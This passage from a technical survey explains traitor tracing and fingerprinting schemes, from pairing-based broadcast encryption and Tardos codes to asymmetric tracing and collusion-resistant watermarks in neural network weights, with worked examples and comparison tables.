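Boneh, Sahai and Waters (2006), in *Fully Collusion Resistant Traitor Tracing with Short Ciphertexts and Private Keys*, found an efficient test that works against coalitions of any size. They number the recipients from 1 to n and let the distributor encrypt to recipients i and above. An ordinary broadcast uses i = 1, so everybody can read it. With i = n + 1, nobody can. The encryption must satisfy three conditions:

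- A test ciphertext for i = 1 looks like an ordinary broadcast.
- Nobody can read a ciphertext for i = n + 1, even with all n keys.
- Nobody can tell a ciphertext for i from one for i + 1 without recipient i's key, even with all the other keys.

The distributor sends the decoder many random messages encrypted for each value of i and records how often it decrypts them. Only recipient i loses access when the value goes from i to i + 1, so if the success rate falls at that step, the distributor accuses recipient i.

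Suppose five recipients are ordered Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve. Ben and Dan have built a decoder that works on 90 percent of ordinary broadcasts. If Ben's key stops working, the decoder uses Dan's instead and succeeds 60 percent of the time. The table shows what the distributor might see with 1,000 probes at each step.

| Recipients who can decrypt | True success rate | Measured rate | Person just removed | Measured drop |
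|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 90% | 90.4% | | |
| Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eve | 90% | 89.3% | Ana | 1.1 points |
| Cleo, Dan, Eve | 60% | 61.1% | Ben | 28.2 points |
| Dan, Eve | 60% | 58.8% | Cleo | 2.3 points |
| Eve | 0% | 0% | Dan | 58.8 points |
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | Eve | 0 points |

Cleo's drop of 2.3 points is entirely sampling error. Under Boneh and colleagues' rule, the distributor accuses any recipient whose measured drop is at least ε/4n, where ε is the decoder's success rate. The threshold here is 0.9/20, or 4.5 points, so the distributor would correctly accuse Ben and Dan. With 1,000 probes per step, however, Cleo has a 2 percent chance of being falsely accused. With 100 probes the chance is about 26 percent, and with 10,000 it is about 4 in 100 billion.

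### Why a real drop cannot happen at an innocent

Suppose the true success rate fell by 10 points when the distributor removed Cleo, although the colluders never had her key. Somebody with everyone else's keys could then use the decoder to break the encryption. They would give it a ciphertext that is for either "Cleo and above" or "Dan and above", and guess "Cleo and above" if the decoder decrypts it correctly and "Dan and above" otherwise. They would be right 55 percent of the time, but the third condition allows only a negligible advantage over 50 percent.

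This is a hybrid argument. It goes from a broadcast that everyone can read to one that no one can read in a series of small changes, and examines each change. It also shows that the distributor will catch at least one colluder, because the decoder's success rate starts at ε and ends near zero, and it can fall only at recipients whose keys the colluders had.

The third condition already gives the attacker every key except Cleo's, so the protection of innocents holds however many recipients collude. It depends on computational assumptions, which Tardos's proof does not need. Boneh and colleagues rely on the difficulty of certain problems in groups with pairings, operations that combine two group elements into an element of another group. The tracing key must also stay secret, because colluders who could tell the test ciphertexts apart could program a decoder to fail exactly when Cleo lost access.

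### Too few probes, and decoders that remember

With many recipients, the drop that triggers an accusation becomes so small that sampling error is a serious danger. The 2006 conference paper calls for 8λn ln n/ε probes per step, where λ is a security parameter, typically 128. For a million recipients and a decoder that works half the time, this is about 28 billion probes. The typical sampling error in a measured drop is then about 4 in a million, but the distributor would accuse anyone with a drop of at least 1 in 8 million. Almost half of the innocent recipients tested at steps where the decoder still works half the time would be accused. The number of probes has to grow with the square of n/ε, and reducing each innocent recipient's risk to one in a billion would take about 10¹⁵ per step.

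A distributor can avoid most of this probing by raising the threshold for accusation. Ten colluders can spread the fall in success rate over at most ten drops, so at least one drop is ε/10 or more. For a decoder that works 90 percent of the time, that is 9 percentage points. If the distributor set the threshold at 4.5 points, about 10,300 probes per step would keep each innocent recipient's risk below one in a billion, even with a million recipients. A larger coalition could escape accusation by dividing the fall into smaller drops, but the risk to innocent recipients would stay the same. The distributor can also use binary search to skip long runs of recipients over which the success rate doesn't change.

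The proof assumes that the decoder has no memory. If the distributor tests the steps in order, a simple counter in the decoder is enough to frame someone. In the example, a decoder that works normally for 3,000 probes and then stops for good would succeed at "Cleo and above" but always fail at "Dan and above", so the entire fall would appear at Cleo.

Naor and Pinkas assume that the distributor can reset the decoder, which removes the danger. Sending the probes for all the steps in random order also protects Cleo. The decoder can't distinguish the two kinds of ciphertext on either side of her, so it can't time its failures to hit only one kind. The decoder may still shut down before the distributor has enough evidence against anyone.

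### Fitting a million recipients into a grid

If every recipient had their own part of the ciphertext, the distributor could remove one by scrambling that part, but the ciphertext would grow in proportion to the number of recipients. Boneh and colleagues instead place the recipients in a square grid, with one ciphertext component for each row and each column. For a million recipients, the grid has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and the ciphertext needs about 6,000 group elements. Each recipient has a key of constant size and decrypts by pairing the components for their own row and column.

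To remove everyone before a certain position, the distributor randomises all the earlier rows. The row containing that position is harder to handle, because scrambling a column would normally shut out recipients in every row. The group therefore has two independent parts, and the distributor scrambles the earlier columns in only one of them. Later rows use only the other part, so their recipients keep access. The row containing the position uses both parts, so its recipients in the scrambled columns lose access.

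For moderate coalitions, Boneh and Franklin's ciphertext is much shorter, with 41 elements for a coalition limit of 20 members, though it would reach 6,000 elements at a limit of about 3,000. But a fixed limit can turn out to be far too low. In *Traitors Collaborating in Public*, Billet and Phan argue that coalitions can grow to sizes that designers had considered unrealistic, and they consider this a threat to the related system used on Blu-ray and HD-DVD discs.

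### Fingerprinting codes inside encryption

Codes such as Tardos's can make the header even shorter. Billet and Phan's *Efficient Traitor Tracing from Collusion Secure Codes* gives the distributor two keys for each position of the code, one for 0 and one for 1. Each recipient gets the keys that match the bits of their codeword. In the simplest version, the distributor picks one position at random and encrypts the session key under both of its keys. Every recipient has one of these keys, so two encryptions are enough however many there are.

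To trace a decoder, the distributor replaces one of the two encryptions at a position with junk. If the decoder still works, it must contain the other key. It may contain both if the colluders' codewords differ at that position. Repeating this for every position gives a leaked word, which the distributor can score like any other.

The storage burden moves to the recipients, who each need one key for every mark. For the version of Tardos's code that uses 210,000 marks to resist 10 colluders, each recipient's keys take up 3.4 megabytes at 16 bytes per key. To resist coalitions of any size, the code's length must grow with the square of the number of recipients. With Tardos's original constants, each of a million recipients would need about 34 petabytes of keys.

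Colluders can also leave both keys for a position out of the decoder. The decoder then fails when the distributor uses that position, so the distributor finds an erased symbol there even if all the colluders had the same one, which the marking assumption rules out.

Making the code longer and tracing with the positions the colluders haven't erased protects innocents, but it is not enough to catch the colluders. Billet and Phan argue that it is enough because all positions follow the same rules. Innocents are safe because the colluders don't know their marks and so can't erase positions in a way that raises an innocent's score. But under Tardos's original score, a coalition's expected total comes entirely from positions where all its members have a 1, which for ten colluders are about 17 percent of the code. If they erase exactly those, their decoder still works about 83 percent of the time,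 but their average score is around zero, like an innocent's.

According to an update to the paper, the code has to be longer by a factor logarithmic in the number of colluders. Codes designed for erasures solve the problem more directly. One method is to add dummy marks, as Steinke and Ullman do.

The distributor can also make a decoder with erasures less reliable by splitting the session key into shares and encrypting each one at a different random position. With ten shares, a decoder that lacks the keys for 17 percent of the positions works only about 15 percent of the time. The header grows tenfold but still doesn't depend on the number of recipients. The scheme is then threshold tracing again, since a distributor that traces only reliable decoders can assume that they contain the keys for nearly all the positions.

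Zhandry later proved that splitting a message into separately encrypted pieces works in general. His method turns a scheme that can trace only reliable decoders into one that can also trace weak decoders, without making the keys longer. If a decoder recovers a message of 100 pieces 1 percent of the time, and the pieces succeed or fail independently, it must recover each piece about 95 percent of the time. Much of the proof deals with the possibility that the pieces are not independent.

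### Shorter keys and ciphertexts without a limit

For 14 years, no scheme based on pairings improved on the square-root sizes of 2006. Boneh and Waters (2006), in *A Fully Collusion Resistant Broadcast, Trace, and Revoke System*, kept the ciphertexts at that size and let the sender exclude traced recipients from later broadcasts. Their tracing needs no secrets, so anybody can test a decoder, but each recipient's key also grows with √n.

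In 2018, Goyal, Koppula and Waters instead based their scheme on a lattice problem, the difficulty of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. They use the same method of removing recipients one at a time, but their ciphertexts stay essentially the same size however many recipients there are. Zhandry points out that they do not discuss the size of the recipients' keys.

In 2020, Zhandry reduced the size of the public key, recipients' keys and ciphertexts to the cube root of n, again with pairings. For a million recipients, that is a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. Another version has ciphertexts of constant size, but recipients' keys grow in proportion to n. It starts from a "risky" scheme, which traces a decoder with a probability of only about 1/n. The distributor runs enough independent copies of this scheme that at least one is likely to succeed,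 gives every recipient a key for each copy, and broadcasts with one copy chosen at random. The risky scheme's low success rate means the distributor may catch nobody, but it does not put innocent recipients at risk.

In *Traitor Tracing with N^(1/3)-Size Ciphertexts*, Gong, Luo and Wee kept cube-root ciphertexts and made the recipients' keys constant in size. In *Optimal Traitor Tracing from Pairings*, Zhandry (2024) then made the public key, recipients' keys and ciphertexts all independent of n. This scheme has the best possible growth, but it uses the internal code of its cryptographic components, and such constructions usually have a large fixed overhead.

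The following table compares how the sizes grow, leaving out constants and, for the schemes without a limit, logarithmic factors.

| Scheme | Collusion limit | Ciphertext or header | Recipient's key | Innocents above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key table | c | c² log n | c log n | Protected if accusations require a minimum number of matches |
| Boneh and Franklin | c | c | 1 | c + 1 colluders can frame them |
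| Tardos's code inside encryption | None if the length grows with n² | 1 | n² | Not applicable |
| Boneh, Sahai and Waters | None | √n | 1 | Not applicable |
| Zhandry (2020) | None | ∛n | ∛n | Not applicable |
| Gong and colleagues | None | ∛n | 1 | Not applicable |
| Zhandry (2024) | None | 1 | 1 | Not applicable |

### Leaks that contain no keys

None of these schemes can trace a colluder who passes on the decrypted film, because every recipient decrypts the same film. Forwarding only the session keys takes much less data. Chen assumes that frequent changes of session key make this impractical, but a two-hour film with a new 16-byte key every minute has less than two kilobytes of session keys. Even a new key every second adds up to only 115 kilobytes. Anyone who receives the encrypted broadcast could decrypt it with this small file, which can't be traced to a colluder because every recipient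 has the same session keys.

To trace such leaks, the distributor must give recipients different content or different session keys. Billet and Phan describe a method by Kiayias and Yung, originally intended for decoders with memory, that does both. The distributor prepares two versions of a segment with different watermarks and encrypts them under different session keys. Recipients with a 0 at the chosen position of their codeword can open one version and those with a 1 the other. A forwarded segment or session key then reveals one symbol of a colluder's codeword, and a long enough leak reveals a word that the distributor can trace. The distributor must broadcast each marked segment twice.

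## Protecting recipients from a dishonest distributor

The guarantees so far assume that the distributor is honest. A dishonest one can leak a copy with Cleo's marks and accuse her, as Camenisch (2000) points out. In the Tardos code with 210,000 marks, the planted copy would give her a score of about 68,000, more than 16 times the threshold. The one-in-a-billion bound limits only how often an innocent recipient passes the threshold by chance, so it doesn't protect her.

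An honest distributor can also be falsely accused. If Ana leaks her copy, she can claim that the distributor planted it, and using a longer code cannot settle the dispute.

Asymmetric tracing addresses both problems by hiding part of each recipient's mark from the distributor. Pfitzmann and Waidner credit the idea to two 1996 papers, one by Birgit Pfitzmann on decryption keys and one by Pfitzmann and Schunter on files. The distributor never sees a recipient's finished copy, but if that copy leaks, the distributor can recover enough from it to convince a judge. Under Pfitzmann and Waidner's definition, honest recipients are protected no matter what everyone else does, and the limit on the number of colluders applies only to the guarantee of catching one.

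### Delivering a mark without seeing it

The basic tool is oblivious transfer. The distributor offers two items and the recipient gets one of them. The distributor doesn't learn which one, and the recipient learns nothing about the other. Magkos, Kotzanikolaou and Chrissikopoulos, in *An Asymmetric Traceability Scheme for Copyright Protection Without Trust Assumptions*, use it to deliver decryption keys:

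1. Everyone knows two numbers, g and C, but nobody knows which power of g equals C. Cleo picks a secret x and sends the distributor gˣ and C/gˣ in random order. She knows the exponent for only one of them.
2. The distributor checks that the two numbers multiply to C. It then takes two valid decryption keys and encrypts one under each number.
3. Cleo decrypts the key whose exponent she knows. She cannot decrypt the other.

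To frame Cleo, the distributor has to guess which of two keys she holds, so it succeeds half the time. Magkos and colleagues expect the risk of exposure to deter it, since Cleo can show a judge her real key if it guesses wrong. But a 50 percent chance of successful framing is far too high for the evidence to be worth much in court. Offering N keys instead of two reduces the chance to 1/N, so a risk of one in a billion would require a billion keys per recipient. Thirty independent choices between two items also have about a billion possible outcomes, but require only 60 items. A codeword made of obliviously delivered marks uses repeated choices of this kind.

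The distributor could also cheat by offering Cleo the same key twice. Magkos and colleagues therefore make it prepare two transfers, one for Cleo to inspect and one for her to use. A distributor that cheated 20 recipients would have a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection, but a distributor that cheated only Cleo would have a 50% chance.

### Recovering proof from a blurred copy

If nobody colludes, the proof can be a single secret number. Cleo chooses it at random, applies a one-way function (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) and signs the result. The signed value commits her to the secret without revealing it. She and the distributor then run a joint computation that embeds the secret in her copy without showing it to the distributor. If the copy leaks, the distributor extracts the secret from it and takes it to a judge, who applies the function and compares the result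 with the value Cleo signed. A match is evidence against Cleo because the distributor could not have calculated the secret from the signed value.

Colluders can break up such a secret by mixing their copies. Many collusion-resistant schemes therefore let the distributor know half of each codeword, which it uses to find a suspect, and keep the other half secret from it until the trial. Colluders must not know which marks belong to which half. Otherwise, Ana and Ben could leak a copy that combines the half the distributor knows from Ana's copy with the secret half from Ben's. The distributor would accuse Ana, but the judge would acquit her because her secret marks would not match the leaked copy.

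In most of these schemes, the accused has to reveal the secret half at the trial. Pfitzmann and Waidner found a way to avoid this. They use an error-correcting code to spread the recipient's secret over the whole codeword, so that each symbol combines a part of the secret with a part chosen by the distributor. After a leak, the distributor identifies a suspect from the parts it chose and discards every symbol that doesn't fit that suspect. It can then reconstruct the secret from the remaining symbols, even if 90 percent of the codeword is missing.

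This protection requires an extremely long code. For a million recipients, 10 colluders and error probabilities of around one in a billion, Pfitzmann and Waidner's formulas give about 10²⁶ marks. They regard their constructions mainly as "constructive proofs of existence".

### Tilting the scores with false biases

Tardos's code is much shorter but harder to make asymmetric. A recipient can't simply choose her own codeword, because her marks have to follow the code's biases, and colluders who know the biases can escape. But if only the distributor knows them, it can lie about them after a leak. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) describes how the distributor could frame a recipient this way without planting a copy.

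Suppose Cleo and the leaked word both have a 1 at a position where the true bias is 0.9. This match is worth ⅓ of a point, but if the distributor claims that the bias was 0.1, it is worth 3 points.

The distributor can raise Cleo's score simply by picking positions at random and replacing their biases with new ones drawn from Tardos's distribution. With the cutoff for three colluders, each new bias adds an average of 2.16 points where Cleo matches the leaked word and subtracts the same amount where she doesn't. If the colluders copy each mark from a random member, an innocent recipient matches in about three quarters of positions, so each replacement raises Cleo's score by about 1.08 points on average.

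In a code with 1,000 marks and three colluders, the distributor can give Cleo the average score of a real colluder, about 212 points, by replacing about 20 percent of the biases. A judge who checks whether the biases follow Tardos's distribution will find nothing wrong. If the judge also asks for everyone's codewords, the distributor can invent new ones for all the recipients except Cleo. The judge would have to examine another recipient's actual copy to discover the fraud.

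### A Tardos code with hidden marks

To prevent this, Charpentier and colleagues make the distributor commit to the biases in advance and let recipients draw their marks blindly:

1. **Commitment.** The distributor rounds each bias to a fraction such as 20/100. For that mark it publishes 100 encrypted entries, 20 of which contain a 1 and 80 a 0. The entries are the same for all recipients and go into a public directory that nobody can alter.
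2. **Blind draw.** The distributor shuffles the 100 keys to these entries, encrypts each one and sends them to Cleo. She picks one, adds her own layer of encryption and returns it. The distributor removes its layer without learning which key she picked, and Cleo then removes hers. She can now open one entry, which contains a 1 with probability 20 percent, but she doesn't learn the bias.
3. **Disclosure of half the codeword.** The distributor uses the same procedure, with the roles reversed, to learn Cleo's marks in half of the positions. It chooses the same positions for every recipient, and Cleo doesn't find out which they are.
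4. **Delivery.** Cleo sends her marks under homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. For each segment, the distributor calculates "version 0 + Cleo's mark × (version 1 − version 0)" without decrypting anything. Cleo decrypts the result and gets the version that matches her mark.
5. **Trial.** After a leak, the distributor scores everyone on the half it knows and sends the judge a list of suspects. The judge obtains the keys to the directory from the distributor and reads the true biases. Each suspect hands over the keys from the blind draw, which show what marks they received. The judge can then calculate their scores.

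The distributor could still plant a copy containing the half of Cleo's codeword that it knows, so the judge must be able to convict on the secret half alone, which doubles the length of the code. In the secret half, the distributor is in the same position as a coalition that doesn't have Cleo's copy. Whatever it writes there is independent of her marks, and Tardos's proof protects her even from someone who knows the biases.

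Recipients can also cheat during delivery. If all the colluders drew a 1 for some mark, one could claim a 0 to get the other version of that segment. The distributor therefore asks each recipient to prove up to about 50 of the marks it already knows. Charpentier and colleagues calculate the chance of catching colluders who lie about every mark on which they agree, but a coalition that lies less often would be harder to catch.

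A dishonest distributor can also rig the draw so that an accomplice gets whatever marks they want. This defeats attempts to trace that accomplice but does not help the distributor frame Cleo.

### The cost of hidden delivery

For ten colluders, doubling the earlier estimate of 10,400 marks gives 20,800. With 100 entries per mark, the distributor has to send each recipient about two million encrypted keys before it sends any of the film. The film also doubles in size, even when tightly packed, because an encrypted number in the Paillier system, which Charpentier and colleagues suggest for delivery, takes up twice as much space as the largest number it can hold.

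*PSUM* (2017), a proposal for distributing media between peers, considers asymmetric protocols impractical because they need too much bandwidth and computation. It considers the drawback of relying on a trusted third party acceptable if doing so makes them usable. However, the protocols it cites as examples date from 2010 or earlier, and later work has greatly reduced the bandwidth needed.

In 2015, Kiayias, Leonardos and colleagues published a protocol based on Tardos codes. With ordinary oblivious transfer, the distributor sends both versions of each segment and the recipient can open only one. Their protocol uses a more compact homomorphic encryption, so the total transmission gets as close as desired to the size of one copy of the film if the file is large enough. Their security model also covers participants who quit the protocol partway and accusations that the distributor later has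 to withdraw. Papaevgeniou implemented an earlier version in a graduate thesis from Athens, *Oblivious Downloading Protocol with Asymmetric Fingerprinting*.

Even this protocol uses more bandwidth than a shared broadcast, because the distributor has to encrypt and send a separate copy of the film to each recipient. Sending a five-gigabyte film to a million people still takes about five petabytes of traffic.

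### Keys issued by agents or an arbiter

Hidden delivery is unnecessary if someone other than the distributor issues the keys. Kurosawa and Desmedt's *Optimum Traitor Tracing and Asymmetric Schemes* proposes one scheme with several agents and another with a single arbiter.

In a small example of the first scheme, two agents have the secret formulas 3 + 2x and 5 + x. Cleo is recipient number 4, so the agents send her 11 and 9, and she adds them to get her key, 20. The public key contains g⁸ and g³, which correspond to the combined formula, 8 + 3x. If the distributor finds the key 20 in a pirate decoder, a judge can check that g²⁰ = g⁸ × (g³)⁴ without help from the agents. With the large numbers used in practice, nobody can work out Cleo's key from the public values. Kurosawa and Desmedt state that if discrete logarithms are hard to compute, the distributor cannot frame anyone, even with the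 help of all but one of the agents. They leave the proof for a later version of the paper.

Their statement doesn't cover a distributor that also controls some recipients. The formula in the example describes a straight line, so any two recipients who pool their keys can work out everyone else's. In general, one more colluder than the limit is enough. A distributor could therefore sign up for its own service under false names. With a collusion limit of 20, it would need 21 fake subscriptions to calculate Cleo's key and frame her.

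In the other scheme, the arbiter gives the distributor two secret polynomials. Each recipient gets one point on each polynomial, which only the arbiter and that recipient know. The distributor can encrypt with the polynomials, but to frame somebody it has to guess a pair of points that a recipient holds. For a million recipients and arithmetic modulo a prime of about a billion, its chance of guessing such a pair is about one in 10¹². This guarantee needs no computational assumption, but the keys are secure for only one session key. Magkos and colleagues find it unacceptable to trust an arbiter or agents in this way.

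When colluders combine their keys into one that belongs to nobody, as described in the previous section, the distributor cannot name anyone to the judge. Kurosawa, Desmedt and Burmester later fixed this problem with a new tracing algorithm, according to Magkos and colleagues. Colluders could also evade tracing in the first two efficient public-key schemes that were asymmetric. A repaired version can prove the guilt of everyone who contributed to a pirate key, but only if the distributor can extract that key from the decoder.

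A newer approach removes the key issuer. In *Traitor Tracing Without Trusted Authority from Registered Functional Encryption* (Branco, Lai and colleagues, 2025), recipients generate their own keys and register only the public part. Anyone can combine the registered keys into the public parameters for the broadcast and check the result. With 1,024 recipients, encryption takes about 50 milliseconds and decryption about 4.

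Branco and colleagues present two schemes. One has a public tracing algorithm, so a judge can repeat the test on a decoder instead of relying on the distributor's results. Its security proof uses the generic group model, which assumes that attackers can't exploit any structure in how the group elements are written. The other scheme's proof doesn't need this assumption, but the scheme is secure only against a limited number of colluding recipients.

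### What a judge can check

The table compares the evidence a judge has under each arrangement. It includes a simple precaution in which the distributor deposits an encrypted list of codewords and biases before distributing any copies. This prevents the distributor from changing the biases later, but not from planting a copy.

| Arrangement | What the judge can verify | How the distributor could still frame someone |
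|---|---|---|
| The distributor keeps all the records | The calculation of the score | Plant a copy or change the records |
| The distributor deposits codewords and biases in advance | The records are unchanged | Plant a copy |
| Agents or an arbiter issue keys | The leaked key belongs to the accused | Get help from the arbiter or all the agents, or exceed the agent scheme's collusion limit with fake subscriptions |
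| The recipient has secret marks or generates their own key | The leak depends on a secret that the distributor never received | Obtain the recipient's copy or key |

The judge may also need the accused to cooperate, as in Charpentier and colleagues' protocol. Pfitzmann and Waidner point out that the accused may have forgotten the password to their secrets, or died. A judge who treats missing secrets as proof of guilt will convict innocent people who have lost theirs, but otherwise colluders can claim to have lost theirs too. *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-Repudiation* (Pfitzmann and Sadeghi, 2000) avoids this dilemma with a scheme in which the distributor has enough evidence to convince a judge without the accused's help.

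Cleo can be easier to frame after an acquittal than before the trial, because a distributor that learns her secret marks during the trial can plant a second copy containing her full codeword. The judge therefore has to keep the marks confidential or refuse to accept them as evidence about any later leak of the same film.

These arrangements, like ordinary tracing, do not show how a copy left its recipient's possession. A hacker who takes the film from Cleo's laptop gets its secret marks too. The hacker could even be the distributor, which often supplies the app that plays the film. If the app secretly sends back the decrypted file, the distributor learns everything that the oblivious transfer was supposed to hide. Pfitzmann and Waidner's definition does limit the damage from a theft by tying each proof to a description of one purchase, so somebody who steals one film from Cleo cannot use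 it to convict her of leaking another.

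## Marks hidden in model weights

A distributor can mark a film by preparing two versions of each segment. In a neural network, the distributor can instead mark the weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Small changes to the weights rarely affect how well the network works, so the distributor can write a codeword into them and read it back from a leaked copy. This is called white-box tracing because the distributor needs the leaked file itself. The next section covers other schemes, such as *BlackCATT* (2026), that trace a model by its answers.

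### Writing a mark by training

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the basic method. For each mark, the distributor draws a secret list of random numbers, one for each weight that will carry the marks, then multiplies each of these weights by its number and adds up the results. The total, called a projection of the weights, stands for 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative.

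Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The distributor adds a penalty for projections with the wrong sign, so training also pushes the weights towards the assigned marks. Large networks have many combinations of weights that work about equally well, and some of these also give projections the right signs. Uchida and colleagues put 256 marks into one layer of an image classifier, which then misclassified 7.97 percent of test images, compared with 8.04 percent without marks. Writing each mark into a single weight instead raised the error to 8.21 percent.

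A recipient could reorder the filters in a layer without changing what the network does. Uchida and colleagues therefore average the filters before calculating the projections, so the order makes no difference. Their main aim was to prove who owned a model, but they also suggested giving each recipient's copy its own marks. The distributor can do this by training one network and then briefly retraining (fine-tuning) a separate copy for each recipient.

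### What averaging does to the marks

Colluders can blur these marks without finding them by averaging their copies weight by weight. Each projection of the result is then the average of the corresponding projections in their copies. In the following example, Ana and Ben average two copies with four marks.

| | Mark 1 | Mark 2 | Mark 3 | Mark 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's assigned mark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
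| Projection in Ana's copy | +1.1 | +1.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Ben's assigned mark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Projection in Ben's copy | +1.3 | −1.4 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| Projection after averaging | +1.2 | −0.2 | +0.05 | −0.2 |
| Mark the distributor reads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Mark 1 survives the averaging. At marks 2 and 3 the copies disagree, so the average takes the bit from the copy with the larger projection. At mark 4, both colluders should have a 1, but fine-tuning failed to give Ben's copy the right sign, and the average decodes to 0. The marking assumption rules out this change because both colluders were assigned the same bit.

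Marks can also change after averaging. Mark 3 is so close to zero that a little more training could flip it. The original argument for the marking assumption was that blind tampering breaks a program, but neural networks tolerate a lot of it. In one experiment described below, two image classifiers kept their accuracy until more than 90 percent of their weights were removed. The marks also survived, because each is spread over many weights, but they are not guaranteed to survive every change.

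When copies of a model are fine-tuned from the same network, colluders can average their weights and usually still have a working model. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, tested this on image generators whose marks the distributor reads from the generated pictures. With most marking methods, averaging two copies hardly changed image quality, but each colluder's codeword then matched only about 75 percent of the recovered marks, the share expected if marks were chosen at random wherever the two codewords differed. In *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026), averaging marked recordings made tracing fail in 87.7 to 99.7 percent of trials across five systems.

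Fei and colleagues warn that a distributor may attribute an averaged model to somebody who took no part in making it. Under their rule, the distributor names a recipient only if at least 41 of 48 marks match. If an innocent recipient's marks behave like coin flips, the chance of such a match is about 3 in 10 million, so the distributor is more likely to catch nobody than to accuse that recipient.

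Their own defence makes averaged copies useless. Before issuing a copy, the distributor reorders and rescales some of the model's internal channels differently for each recipient, without changing the output. Averaging two such copies mixes unrelated channels. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, the score rose from 24 to about 80. This discourages collusion, but it doesn't help identify colluders, whose codewords still matched only about 75 percent of the marks.

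### Codes designed for averages

If the distributor can measure projections precisely, an average of the colluders' marks contains more information than a string of 0s and 1s. Jiang, Wen and Cheng (2025), in *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting*, use this extra information to identify every member of a coalition. They designed their codes for media files, but the principle applies to any marks that colluders average.

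In an example based on theirs, Ana has the codeword 0110, Ben 0100, Dan 0011, Eve 1001 and Cleo 0000. Ana, Ben and Dan average their copies, and the distributor measures 0, ⅔, ⅔ and ⅓. It knows that there are at most three colluders, so it can reason as follows:

1. The thirds show that there are exactly three colluders.
2. The first value is 0, so no colluder has a 1 there. This clears Eve.
3. The fourth value is above 0, so somebody has a 1 there. Of the remaining suspects only Dan does, so Dan is guilty.
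4. Removing Dan's share leaves the average of the other two colluders, which is 0, 1, ½ and 0. Both must have a 1 in the second position. This clears Cleo and leaves Ana and Ben.

The method works for any coalition up to the code's limit, provided that the colluders weight every copy equally and the distributor measures the fractions exactly. If the distributor misread the final ⅓ as 0, it would clear Dan as well as Eve. The second value, ⅔, means that at least one colluder has a 0 in that position, and Cleo would be the only remaining suspect with a 0 there, so this single misreading would be enough to convict her.

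Network weights rarely give such clean fractions. Many training penalties require only that a projection be large enough, so the average of two projections could have almost any value.

### DeepMarks and the bits that survive

The first scheme to give recipients' neural networks collusion-resistant codewords also relied on precise measurements. Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepMarks*, used block designs, which are arrangements of items into groups such that every pair of items appears together equally often. The smallest example in the paper has seven recipients and seven marks:

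| Recipient | Codeword |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0010111 |
| 2 | 0101101 |
| 3 | 0111010 |
| 4 | 1001011 |
| 5 | 1011100 |
| 6 | 1100110 |
| 7 | 1110001 |

The distributor trains each 1 to have the value +1 and each 0 to have the value −1. If recipients 6 and 7 average their copies, the marks become +1, +1, 0, −1, 0, 0 and 0. The distributor counts a mark as 1 only if its value is above 0.85, so it reads 1100000. The result has a 1 only where every colluder has one, and recipients 6 and 7 are the only people with a 1 in both of the first two positions. Every other pair of recipients also leaves a unique pair of 1s.

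With three colluders, one more than this code allows, the evidence can become ambiguous. Recipients 4, 5 and 6 leave only the first 1. Recipients 5, 6 and 7 would leave the same word, so the distributor can't tell whether 4 or 7 is innocent.

Chen and colleagues tested a larger code with 31 recipients and a limit of five colluders, using 10,000 random coalitions of each size. The distributor identified every colluder and accused no innocent recipients when the coalition was within the limit, but false accusations began above it. They marked the two small image classifiers mentioned earlier without reducing their accuracy.

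These results depended on reading every mark correctly. Suppose the second mark in the example drops from 1 to 0.8, below the threshold. The distributor then reads 1000000, which matches four recipients, including 4 and 5, who are innocent. The code cannot allow for such errors, which are common when several parties train a network together.

### ZK-Trace's two kinds of marks

*ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) applies Tardos's code to such a network. In its example, ten stations monitor interference with satellite navigation and train a shared classifier to recognise kinds of jamming and spoofing. They use federated learning, in which each station trains on its own measurements and a server repeatedly averages the results. Every station gets a copy of the finished classifier. If a station leaks its copy, an attacker can find out which kinds of interference the classifier fails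 to detect.

The first kind of mark is public. Anyone can calculate a station's string of 128 identity marks from its public credential. The stations train these marks into the shared model, in 4,800 numbers that rescale signals between the layers. The server can then check whose marks the model contains. In the tests, it recognised 98 percent of stations in the navigation model and all of them in a second model for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. But the server cannot tell from these marks who leaked a copy, because every copy contains all of them. Anyone can also forge them, since copying a station's marks into another model produced a perfect match.

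The second kind of mark is secret. After the shared training, the server fine-tunes a separate copy for each station to carry that station's Tardos codeword. Marking the copies last protects innocent stations. If marked copies went back into the shared training, Cleo's tracing marks could end up in everybody's copy, and a model leaked by Ana would then contain evidence against Cleo.

Karim and colleagues offer two places to put the secret codeword. Weight marks are the signs of 512 projections of the same 4,800 numbers, with a collusion limit of 2. Feature marks are in the network's internal response to 2,048 fixed test inputs, with a collusion limit of 3. For each input, the mark is the sign of one projection of the 512 numbers that the network calculates just before its final decision.

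### A bound for the word actually recovered

Even in a single untampered copy, 12 to 15 percent of the weight marks were read with the wrong sign. When two stations averaged their copies, the marks read from the result were wrong in 11 to 14 percent of the positions where the two codewords agreed. This violates the marking assumption, so a proof that relies on it would not cover these networks.

Tardos's protection of innocents needs only a recovered word that is independent of their codewords, so it holds without that assumption. Karim and colleagues therefore treat the recovered word and the biases as fixed, so that only innocents' marks are random. The reading errors are part of the fixed word, so they don't have to be independent of each other and may even be deliberate.

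The calculation uses the symmetric Tardos score. For N recipients, a threshold z and any positive number α,

Pr[any innocent scores above z] ≤ N × M₁ × M₂ × … × M₅₁₂ × e^(−αz).

Each M is the average of e^(α × score) for a single mark of an innocent recipient. If the bias is p and the recovered mark is 1, then

M = p·e^(α√((1 − p)/p)) + (1 − p)·e^(−α√(p/(1 − p))).

If the recovered mark is 0, both exponents change sign. The distributor knows every bias and every recovered mark, so it can calculate this product for a particular leak. The inequality holds for every α, so the distributor may use whichever α gives the smallest product.

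### Three thresholds for the same code

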